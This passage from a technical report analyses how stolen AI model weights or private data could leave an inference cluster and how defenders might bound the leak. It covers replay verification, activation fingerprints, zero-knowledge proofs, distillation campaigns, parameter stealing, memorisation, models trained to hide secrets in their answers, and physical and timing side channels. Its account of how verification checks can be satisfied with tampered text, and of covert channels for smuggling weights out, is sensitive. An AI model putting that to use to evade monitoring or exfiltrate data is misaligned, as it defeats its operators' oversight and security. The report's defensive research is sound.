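This test is much stricter than replay requires, since a difference in the last bit of a score rarely changes the token. Gemma 3 also isn't on vLLM's list of tested models. But the results show that an operator can't switch on a "deterministic" mode and assume that prefill will reproduce the server's scores. The operator has to test the exact model and settings in use, or have the verifier generate the text again one token at a time, which is slower than prefill.

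Vosti, the system in the last row, comes with a computer-checked proof that a request's scores don't depend on how the server schedules or stores its work. It matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but was slower than both programs' default modes. Vosti runs on only one chip and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so it couldn't serve the 1 TB model in the running scenario. Its guarantee holds for one fixed combination of model, software and hardware.

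That condition is awkward for security because exact reproduction favours a verifier identical to the production servers, and a single flaw could then compromise both. An operator would prefer to run the verifier on different hardware and software.

### What exact reproduction would achieve

If the scores match exactly and a trusted machine supplies the seed, the verifier accepts only one token at each position, so the earlier bound, $\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$, is zero for every response it checks. A thief can hide data in the text only by tampering with responses that the verifier doesn't replay.

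Suppose the operator in the running scenario replays 0.02% of messages as they go out. On average, a thief could send about 5,000 tampered messages before the operator replayed one. At 2 KB each, those messages would carry at most 10 MB, or one hundred-thousandth of the weights.

By comparison, the measured bound for replay with rounding errors allows 5 GB a day to leak indefinitely. The improvement is large, but so is the burden on an operator that is short of chips. Matching the verifier's chips and software to the production servers is much less of a burden and removes a lot of the noise, so it makes sense to do that first.

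The fixed order that Rinberg and colleagues suggest for near-ties is also easy to apply, but it may only change which cases are ambiguous. With seed B, "grey" beat "blue" by 0.007, so a rule that picks the alphabetically first word whenever the lead is under 0.05 would choose "blue" despite a rounding error of 0.01. But the same error could push a lead of 0.045 past the cut-off, making a previously clear case ambiguous. The rule also makes the model slightly favour words that come early in the alphabet.

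### Activation fingerprints

A server can record evidence of how it computed the scores instead of making them identical. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and keeps the 128 largest, because rounding errors mostly disturb small values. To save space, it stores the values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

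The verifier runs a prefill pass over the text, finds its own 128 largest values and compares them with the polynomial, allowing for small differences. In the team's tests, this check accepted every honest run, even across different chips, and rejected every run with a different model or an altered prompt. It was less reliable at distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic.

Activation-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, uses a simpler fingerprint. The server and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix $P$, which reduces an activation vector $a$ of 4,096 or more numbers to perhaps eight. The server records $f = Pa$, the verifier computes $\hat f = P\hat a$ from its own activations, and the distance $\lVert f - \hat f \rVert$ measures how much they disagree. A few numbers are enough because random projections roughly preserve distances. Activation-DiFR needed only two tokens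 to distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly, whereas Token-DiFR needed about 300. Its fingerprints also used 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods.

However, neither fingerprint shows where the text came from. Suppose the seed should produce "The sky is grey" and a thief sends "The sky is clear". The server can run the genuine model over the thief's sentence and record the activations, which will match when the verifier does the same. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as proof that the text can be reconstructed, not that the model generated it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge the same gap, since a provider could write the text with a small model and then run the large one over it to produce the fingerprints.

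That trick gains a dishonest provider little, because running the large model is the expense it wanted to avoid. But the trick works for a weight thief, because the genuine model is already on the compromised server and one prefill pass takes little compute. Even random tokens would get a perfect fingerprint, so this method alone does not reduce the covert channel's capacity.

Fingerprints could let more hidden data out if they left the cluster. At about 8 bytes per token, TOPLOC would add 4 TB a day to the running scenario's 1 TB of text, and any check that tolerates rounding errors leaves some room for hidden data. An operator that uses fingerprints, perhaps to catch altered weights or faulty chips, should keep them inside the cluster.

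### Zero-knowledge proofs and audits

A zero-knowledge proof lets a server convince a verifier that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. An outside inspector could therefore check a response without holding the weights. But generating these proofs is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 44 minutes (2,646 seconds) to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters.

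*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) is much faster, though on different models. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and 86 a minute for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raises the top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute, and checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At that top speed, proving all the text in the running scenario would take about 187,000 of these multi-machine setups, and proving a random 0.02% of it would take 37. Both numbers would be far higher in practice, because the scenario's model is hundreds of times the size of GPT-2.

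A proof prevents the server from choosing among possible outputs only if it covers the random draw of each token as well as the scores. DeepProve certifies the complete output sequence, which should be enough for a model that always picks its top-scoring token, because there is no draw. With random sampling, the proof would also have to show that the server used a seed from a trusted machine, and DeepProve's summary of its guarantee doesn't mention seeds. Otherwise, a server could choose a seed that produces the output it wants and still prove that it ran the model correctly.

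The proof itself could carry data out of the cluster if an intruder controls the machine that produces it. Zero-knowledge proofs contain random numbers chosen by the prover, and these could hide a message, as Simmons showed for digital signatures. The safest arrangement is to check the proofs inside the cluster and release only the verdicts.

Commit-and-audit schemes need less computation. The server first commits to a record of how it computed each response by sending the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint that it can't change later. If the verifier audits a response, the server has to reveal parts of the record, and the verifier checks them against the fingerprint. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems in Argentina reports that its scheme, CommitLLM, adds 12% to 14% to the work of serving a model. A routine audit of Llama 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on an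 ordinary processor. If the running scenario's model took as long per token to audit, two processors could check 100,000 messages a day.

CommitLLM lists altered decoding among the problems it aims to solve, so it is evidently meant to cover the step that picks each token. As with a zero-knowledge proof, covering that step prevents the server from leaking data through its choice of tokens only if the server can't choose the seed. The scheme is designed for open-weight models, whose weights are already public, and an operator would have to adapt it for a model with secret weights.

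The same is true of the protocol in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026). It adds no work for the servers beyond running the model, but it splits each request between two servers that must not collude, and an intruder who controlled a whole cluster would control both.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing runs software in a protected area of a chip that the rest of the machine can't read or change. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what it is running. When the software loads, the chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved code.

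Hardware attestation could prevent an intruder from choosing the output tokens, without any replay. If the approved code includes the sampling step, takes its seed from a trusted machine and encrypts each response for the gateway, an intruder elsewhere on the server can't select the tokens but could still delay or drop responses.

Attestation shows which code the chip loaded, not whether that code is safe. If the approved version has a flaw, an intruder can exploit it after the check, and the attestation will still look correct. It will also look correct if somebody slipped malicious code into the approved version. Attestation also depends on the manufacturer's keys staying secret. Researchers published physical attacks in 2025 and 2026 that defeated the protections on commercial chips, so the machines still need guards and locked doors.

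For these reasons, attestation seems better suited to the simpler, more isolated verification server than to the whole production fleet.

The table compares the methods for an intruder who controls the production server. "Closed" refers only to data hidden in the choice of tokens.

| Method | What it guarantees | Cost | What the operator must trust | Effect on the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic kernels with replay | Each checked token is the one the seed prescribes | From about a third more time to nearly four times the chips | Seed source, log, verifier, identical setup | Closed in checked responses |
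| Fixed order for near-ties, with replay | Most near-ties have one accepted answer | Small | Seed source, log, verifier | Perhaps narrower |
| Activation fingerprints | The text is consistent with the model's activations | Up to about 8 bytes per token, plus a prefill pass | Log, verifier | Open |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The server carried out the stated computation | About 0.3 to 0.7 seconds per token for small models, without distributed proving | Cryptography, seed source | Closed in proved responses if the proof covers seeded sampling |
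| Commit-and-audit | Audited parts match a record fixed in advance | 12% to 14% more serving work, plus audits | Cryptography, seed source, random choice of audits | Closed in audited responses if the audit covers seeded sampling |
| Confidential computing | A genuine chip loaded the approved code | Suitable chips and tightly controlled software | Chip maker, approved code, seed source, physical security | Closed if the approved code does the sampling and the protection holds |

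## Leaks through correctly produced outputs

At best, the methods above can prove that the approved model wrote a response from the approved seed. That response can still leak valuable information. A rival can train a model on it, the probabilities sent with it can reveal some of the weights, or it can repeat a private document from the training data. If someone altered the model before the operator approved it, the model may leak information even when it runs exactly as approved.

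### Training an imitator

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the responses of a more capable "teacher". Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of secretly doing it to its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first counts of this activity in February, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger ones in September.

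| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million | About 24,000 across all three companies |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | (as above) |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | (as above) |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
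| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day campaign |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

The Alibaba figure grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. If both counts are right, at least 122 million more followed by the end of July, or over 2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either the campaign sped up or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed.

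Other American companies have made similar complaints. Tangermann's *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* reports that Google described agents that queried its Gemini model up to 100,000 times. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a February 12 letter to a US House committee.

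The defences described so far would be unlikely to detect campaigns of this size. At 2 KB per response, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges total about 300 GB over three months, or 0.3% of the text that the cluster in the running scenario sends in that time. The real responses were probably longer, since many contained code or written-out reasoning, but even at 20 times the length they would make up less than 7% of that text. Every response also has a matching request and would pass replay.

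Individual accounts don't stand out much either. The 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account sent at most about 860, or one every 100 seconds, a rate an ordinary coding agent might reach.

Anthropic therefore looked for links between accounts. It says the signs that exposed DeepSeek included shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It attributed the campaigns to particular companies using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Some of the metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

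These are Anthropic's findings about its competitors, and outsiders can't check them without its logs. The counts include only what Anthropic detected. Some transcripts never pass through a suspicious account, and banning accounts can't recover them. For example, Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from outside vendors.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new safeguards had reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The reduction is in the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Distillers value that reasoning most, but they can still train on ordinary answers. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt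 to get around the safeguards, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

The safeguards wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. In the running scenario of 500 million messages a day, that could still mean up to 500,000 blocked messages a day. Wrongly blocked requests are easier to tolerate than false accusations of theft at the same rate, because a customer can usually recover from a blocked request.

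An attacker can use distillation to steal a model's capabilities without stealing its weights. The student model has its own weights and can differ from the teacher in size and design. It resembles the teacher on the kinds of task in its training data but may behave quite differently on other tasks. It doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards.

The formula for time to exfiltrate doesn't work for distillation, because there is no file of known size to move. An operator can limit how many tokens leave, but that puts no useful bound on how much capability leaks, because no theorem gives the number of tokens needed to copy a skill. Anthropic says its own distillation experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how many fewer.

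The September findings also include a leak in the other direction. Over ten days, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as the work of its Kimi model. Some requests contained working passwords. Because Moonshot itself sent the data out, a check run by Moonshot would not have protected its customers. Customers who replayed the answers using the advertised model's public weights would probably have noticed that another model wrote them, but only after their data had left.

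### Recovering parameters from API answers

Some attacks aim at the weights themselves. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered exact information about the last layer of several OpenAI models by sending ordinary paid queries. The last layer is a matrix $W$ that turns the model's internal state $g$, a list of $h$ numbers, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

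$$z = Wg$$

The number $h$ is the model's width, which roughly indicates its total size. The team found the width of all five models it tested, and OpenAI confirmed the answers. The team also recovered the whole matrix for two older models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
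| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission, and the team deleted the data afterwards. The team chose not to recover the full layer of the three newer models, to keep their weights secure.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. The recovered matrix is also ambiguous, because it equals $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. No amount of querying can remove this ambiguity completely, because some versions of the model with different weights give exactly the same outputs.

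The attack used two optional features of the API. One returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested forbidding the two features in the same request, since having both made the attack ten times cheaper. The attack still worked without the probabilities, but the best method then needed 3.7 queries for each score, about 15 times as many as the best method with them.

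Later work has tried to hide the width and explain why nobody has got past the last layer. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes slightly distorting the scores with a private function of the model's internal state, so that they no longer reveal the width. Plain random noise may not hide it. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) could still read the width of a toy model through noise about as large as the scores, although the recovered matrix became less accurate as the noise increased.

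Khilar then looked one layer deeper in a toy model. In one matrix of 2,048 parameters, 1,792 (87.5%) could vary without changing any output, so no attacker could work out their values from the outputs.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the parameters that can't be recovered are the ones that make no difference to the outputs. A thief could use any set of weights that gives the same outputs. In practice, the deeper layers are protected because nobody knows an efficient way to find such a set for a large model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond one layer, but they didn't prove that it can't be done.

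A general bound does exist on what answers can reveal about weights. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $C$ for all the answers an attacker collects, then

$$I(\theta; C) \le H(C)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is the number of bits that the answers reveal about the weights. A text token carries at most 16 bits, so pinning down 1 TB of arbitrary weights would take at least $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens, a full day of the running scenario's traffic. If the API also returned five probabilities per token at 32 bits each, the limit would rise to 176 bits per token and the minimum would fall to about two hours of traffic. No known attack comes anywhere near this rate. But the comparison shows why withholding probabilities is a cheap precaution.

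### Training data repeated from memory

Language models can memorise passages of their training data and repeat them word for word. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, notes that models memorise text more readily the more often it occurs in that data. When a model repeats a private document this way, replay confirms the response because it is the model's genuine output.

Published extraction rates vary widely with the text and the model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported extracting over 10,000 distinct memorised passages from ChatGPT with $200 of queries. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues measured how much of the first Harry Potter novel they could extract nearly verbatim from commercial models. They got 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro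 and 70.3% from Grok 3. With the models' safeguards bypassed, they got 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4% from GPT-4.1.

A famous novel is close to the worst case, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. These rates are weak evidence of the risk for a medical record that occurs once in the training data. To estimate the risk for rare text, a developer can plant canaries, which are random strings added to the training data for testing.

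Suppose the canary is "The access code is" followed by nine random digits. After training, the developer ranks all the possible codes by how likely the model finds them. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, define the canary's exposure as

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

where $|R|$ is the number of possible codes, here a billion. If the model has memorised the canary perfectly, it ranks first and has an exposure of about 30 bits. A code that the model never saw would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit.

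High exposure proves that the model memorised the canary, but low exposure is weaker evidence that it did not. If a developer plants 100 canaries and can extract none, the true extraction rate for such strings is probably below 3% (with 95% confidence). This bound applies only to strings of that kind, repeated that many times, and to that method of extraction, and real secrets may be easier to memorise than random digits.

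Near-duplicate filters can be applied to either the training data or the outputs. Before training, a developer can remove documents that nearly match others. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained on data filtered this way produced memorised text about ten times less often. Filtering can show that few close copies remain in the data, but not that the model has not memorised a document it saw once.

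An output filter compares each response with an index of protected text and blocks close matches. If the index is complete, the filter can guarantee, for example, that no response contains 50 consecutive tokens from a protected document. It can't guarantee anything about paraphrases or translations, and a 50-token threshold would miss short items such as phone numbers. The index also contains the protected text, so the operator has to guard it as carefully as the original.

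### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the one method here with a mathematical bound that covers every possible extraction attempt. It limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let $A$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

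$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The guarantee also covers anything anyone later computes from the model, including all its responses to all prompts.

For example, if $\varepsilon = 2$, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4. Suppose an attacker who queries a model trained without your record has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing your diagnosis. Adding your record to the training data can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus $\delta$, which should be tiny.

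Canaries can expose a false claim of differential privacy. With $\varepsilon = 2$, a test that wrongly reports 1% of absent canaries as present can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of those that are present. If the test finds half of them, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 3.9, so the developer has made a mistake somewhere. If the test doesn't exceed the limit, the claim could still be false, because a better test might exceed it.

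Developers usually meet the definition by limiting how far each record can move the weights in any training step and then adding random noise. Large models seldom have this guarantee because the noise makes them worse, and compensating takes very large batches of data and much more computing. Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025, has $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, but only 1 billion parameters. Google judged it comparable to models trained without the guarantee about five years earlier.

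The definition also fits web data poorly. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, while facts about one person may be spread over many documents. The protection also weakens with every copy of a record. Ten copies can raise $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 20, and $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, so the chance of a correct guess could rise from one in a billion to almost one in two. A developer who wants a meaningful guarantee has to remove duplicates first and decide whether to protect documents or people.

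### A model altered to leak

A thief who can influence training can leak secrets without tampering with the server. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of AI services, treats people who control training data, checkpoints or adapters as a separate class of attacker. Such a person could train a model to take secrets from its prompts and hide them in its answers, as in the earlier example of the bank.

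These answers pass replay because the verifier runs the same altered weights. A model doesn't normally read its own weights as input, so it is more likely to leak what it does read, such as customers' prompts or the files that an AI agent opens.

Ordinary quality tests may not reveal that a model has been altered to leak. When Westphal and colleagues altered five open models in this way, the models' average scores on six standard tests fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points, and by 1.3 to 8.3 points after further training to avoid detection. A developer could attribute some of the smaller drops to routine fine-tuning. The activation-based detectors described earlier can help, but they have also missed altered models.

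Provenance checks establish where a set of weights came from. The register of fingerprints that protects the verifier's reference model can't reveal tampering before the operator approved the weights. To cover training, the developer can keep a signed record that links each checkpoint to the previous one and to the data and code used in between. Inspectors can then repeat randomly chosen stretches of training and check whether they get the recorded result, allowing for rounding differences. Even a perfect match shows only that the developer trained the model as recorded. If the recorded data was poisoned, repeating the training would reproduce the leak, and the results would still match.

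The operator can use a checkpoint from before the tampering as an independent reference, sending the same prompts to it and to the later model and investigating where their outputs differ. Legitimate training also changes a model, so the comparison works best over a short, well-documented stretch of training in which few changes should have occurred.

The operator can also use the earlier checkpoint to limit leaks. If the operator releases a response of $\ell$ tokens only when the old model gives it a probability of at least $2^{-\ell r}$, the response can carry at most $\ell r$ bits, whatever the new model was trained to do. This follows from the counting argument used for perplexity filters. But $r$ has to be large enough to let through responses that are legitimately better than the old model's. If $r$ is 1.5 bits per token, for illustration, up to 94 GB a day could still leave the cluster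 in the running scenario, enough for 940,000 private documents of 100 KB each.

A bound that loose does little to protect private prompts, so an operator who can't trace a model's training should keep it away from confidential data or make sure that no outsider can read its answers.

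## Timing, power and other side channels

All the limits on what a thief can hide in a response cover only its content. Information could also leave the cluster through the timing of a response that passes replay, or through the power draw, noise, cooling-water temperature and radio emissions of the machines that generated it. A defender has to list everything that crosses the cluster's boundary and measure how much information each route could carry.

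### The Shannon-Hartley formula

The defender doesn't need to guess how a thief would encode the data, because a formula limits every possible code. For a signal mixed with ordinary random noise, the capacity in bits per second is

$$C = B \log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR})$$

Here $B$ is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range that gets through. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is signal power divided by noise power.

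When signal and noise are equally strong, the logarithm is 1, so the capacity in bits per second equals the bandwidth in hertz. A 1 kHz channel then carries 1 kbit/s and would take about 250 years to move the running scenario's 1 TB of weights. A 1 MHz channel would take about 93 days. If the thief first shrank the weights 16-fold, the transfer would take about 16 years at 1 kHz or about six days at 1 MHz.

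Weakening a strong signal helps little, since cutting the signal-to-noise ratio from 1,000 to 100 lowers the capacity by only a third. Once the signal is weaker than the noise, each further tenfold cut reduces the capacity almost tenfold. At a ratio of 0.01, the 1 MHz channel carries 14 kbit/s, and the 93 days become about 18 years. Defenders therefore try to push any hidden signal far below the noise by blocking the signal, adding noise or both.

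### MIRI's survey of a data centre

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, applies the formula to a whole building. It considers an unusually hard case, in which the building's owner is the suspect and may have put hidden transmitters inside the servers. An operator guarding its own cluster usually has an easier task, but the physical routes are the same.

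| Route | Reported or estimated rate | Proposed suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves and light in air | 300 kbit/s at close range, 100 kbit/s through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure, jamming, listening antennas |
| Optical fibre | Several Mbit/s (estimate) | Trusted devices that convert light to electricity and back at the boundary |
| Sound in air | 800 kbit/s at 0.7 m, 180 kbit/s at 6 m | Metal sheets, angled air ducts, jamming |
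| Vibration in solids | 17 Mbit/s through 63.5 mm of steel | Air gaps between racks, vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Sound in cooling water | 4 Mbit/s across layers of steel and water | A tank where the water falls through air |
| Electrical signals in power cables | 1 kbit/s with software alone, several Mbit/s with added hardware | Filters, jamming |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kbit/s (estimate) | Electrical grounding of the water and pipes |
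| Physical access | No useful limit | Guards, searches, inspections |

Most of the fastest rates come from purpose-built transmitters under good laboratory conditions. The radio rates are an exception because they came from ordinary memory chips. If time were short, MIRI would therefore deal with radio waves and power cables first.

Jamming would normally deafen the defender's own sensors too. One solution is to pause the jammer at moments the thief can't predict and listen during the gaps. Another is to give the sensor a copy of the noise, so that it can subtract the noise and hear what remains. Ordinary radios have removed 39 decibels of known noise in this way, which is a factor of about 8,000. (Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten.)

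An inspector can test an enclosure by switching on a transmitter inside and measuring the signal outside. To limit leakage over a 1 GHz band to 1 kbit/s, the enclosure must keep any escaping signal 62 decibels below the noise, or about 1.4 million times weaker. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. That may not be enough, because a powerful transmitter's signal may start well above the noise, and holes for air, power and fibre make an enclosure in use leakier than an empty one.

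Power cables are harder to filter because the filter has to let the power through. Commercial filters built to keep signals off power lines can still pass a band about 10 kHz wide. With a signal-to-noise ratio between 1 and 100, each cable could carry 10 to 67 kbit/s. An eight-rack unit has 64 power cables, for a total of 640 kbit/s to 4.3 Mbit/s. At those rates, leaking 1 TB would take three weeks to five months. Filters alone wouldn't suffice, but MIRI expects jamming to bring each cable down to tens of bits per second.

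The overall target is a few kilobits per second. At 5 kbit/s, the full weights would take 51 years to leave, or just over three years if shrunk 16-fold. MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per eight-rack unit, excluding guards and inspections, which is at most about 0.5% of the price of the racks.

However, the target applies to each rack or group of racks, and a large site has many. If 100 enclosures each leaked 5 kbit/s and a thief could collect from all of them, the total would be 500 kbit/s. At that rate, stealing the full weights would take about six months, and stealing shrunk weights would take about 12 days. An operator needs to set a limit for the whole site and divide it among the enclosures.

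The case for optimism also assumes an opponent who must avoid being caught even once, such as a government that has signed an agreement. An ordinary thief may not mind being discovered once the weights are gone, so sensors are less useful against that thief and physical barriers matter more.

### Testing whether the list is complete

MIRI states that the number of independent channels is finite and that defenders can cover them comprehensively. It calls this a strong claim and asks readers to challenge it.

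The survey's list of physical media is fairly complete. A signal has to travel through an electromagnetic field, through matter or inside something that somebody carries out, and it is hard to think of a practical medium the survey omits. It mentions magnetic fields, heat, radioactivity and gravity but sets them aside as too slow.

That is reasonable for weights. Magnetic signals have passed through a metal enclosure at 40 bit/s, a rate at which 1 TB would take over 6,000 years to move but a 256-bit encryption key would take only six seconds. A low-frequency channel can still have a significant rate, because the formula also depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. A band of only 200 Hz could carry 1.3 kbit/s at a ratio of 100, a sizeable part of a target of a few kilobits per second.

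Even a complete list of media doesn't identify every path through a particular building, so a defender who checks off each heading in the survey could still miss paths that fall under those headings. The gap in the water column stops sound and electrical signals, but the water still has to carry heat away. A filter can't remove slow changes in power use without cutting off the power. Converting the light in a fibre removes unexpected colours and polarisations, but it preserves the timing of the messages unless the device also holds them back.

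Shared building services are a likely place to overlook a side channel. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires radio shielding, dedicated power conditioning and hardwired equipment, plus shielded racks for machines that process the protected models. It leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems shared by several protected areas, and how strong the rack shielding needs to be.

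Taking equipment apart can reveal hidden hardware, but inspectors have to take apart a large sample to learn much. Even if a teardown always revealed a hidden device, destroying ten random racks at $4 million each would have only a 10% chance of finding one if 1% of racks contained them. The chance would reach 95% only if over a quarter of the racks did. Radiographic and visual checks are less thorough, but an inspector can afford many more of them.

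The survey was based on three weeks of research, and nobody had yet built and attacked the proposed defence as a whole. The survey is a good checklist for inspecting a site, and its rates show where to begin. A bound for a particular site requires measurements taken there once it is finished.

### Timing

Timing is the most worrying side channel for a public AI service because any customer can see when a response arrives. An attacker doesn't need a hidden transmitter or a receiver near the building.

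Most chat services stream their responses, sending each token as soon as the model generates it. If a recipient could distinguish two delays for each token, timing could carry one bit per token. In the running scenario, that is $5 \times 10^{11}$ bits a day, or 62.5 GB. By comparison, the replay method of Rinberg and colleagues limits leakage through the tokens themselves to about 5 GB a day. Even with every token matching the replay, the full weights could leave through timing in 16 days, or in one day if shrunk 16-fold.

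One bit per token is an illustration rather than a measured rate. The actual rate could be lower, because internet delays blur the arrival times and a server that held back many tokens would become noticeably slower. Finer timing could carry more than one bit, up to $\log_2 m$ bits per token if the recipient can reliably distinguish $m$ delays.

Information can also leak through the timing of anything that two programs share. *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (2014) recounts that when two processes share a scheduler and their jobs are of equal size, one can signal to the other at up to $\log_2\frac{1+\sqrt5}{2}$, or about 0.69 bits, per time slot. A scheduler with 1,000 slots a second could carry nearly 700 bit/s. This is a reason to keep programs that communicate with the outside off the machines that hold the weights.

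A defender can measure timing leaks by changing what a server is doing and checking whether the timing visible from outside changes. In *IOValve*, Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) moved control of a server's network traffic to a small, separate computer on the network card. They then deliberately overloaded parts of the server and measured the round-trip time of messages 1,000 times under each condition.

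They compared the results using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. When messages came from the server's own memory, overloading that memory gave a statistic of 1, so the timing fully revealed the overload. When they came from the separate computer's memory, the statistic fell to 0.069. Overloading the connection between the server and that computer gave 0.09.

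Lee and colleagues treat these last two figures as evidence that the design is robust. The figures are small, but with 1,000 independent measurements on each side, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.061 only about 5% of the time. Either a faint signal got through or conditions drifted between runs. The team took the measurements without the system's fixed sending schedule, and that schedule should hide most of any remaining signal.

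### Random delays and padding

A listener can average out random delays added to blur timing. If each delay has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the average of 100 measurements has a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds.

*Where the Savings Go* (2026) examines this problem in services that reuse computations between customers to save work, where a quick reply can reveal that somebody else sent a similar prompt. One proposed defence adds delays of the size just described. The paper calculates that two listeners could still detect a shift of one generation step with an advantage of at least 0.994, where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Such noise reduces the rate at which a timing channel leaks information but does not stop the leak.

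*Whisper Leak* (2025) tested three defenses against an eavesdropper who tries to identify the topic of an encrypted conversation from the size and timing of its packets. Padding adds dummy data so that message sizes reveal less, batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection sends dummy packets at random moments. The eavesdropper's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100% means perfect classification.

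| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These are modest improvements against someone who only watches the traffic. An intruder on the server can also control when tokens leave it, so these partial measures should help even less against weight theft. *Whisper Leak* favours injected packets over constant timing because they don't slow down the text. That choice makes sense for protecting customers' privacy, but not for putting a firm limit on leaks.

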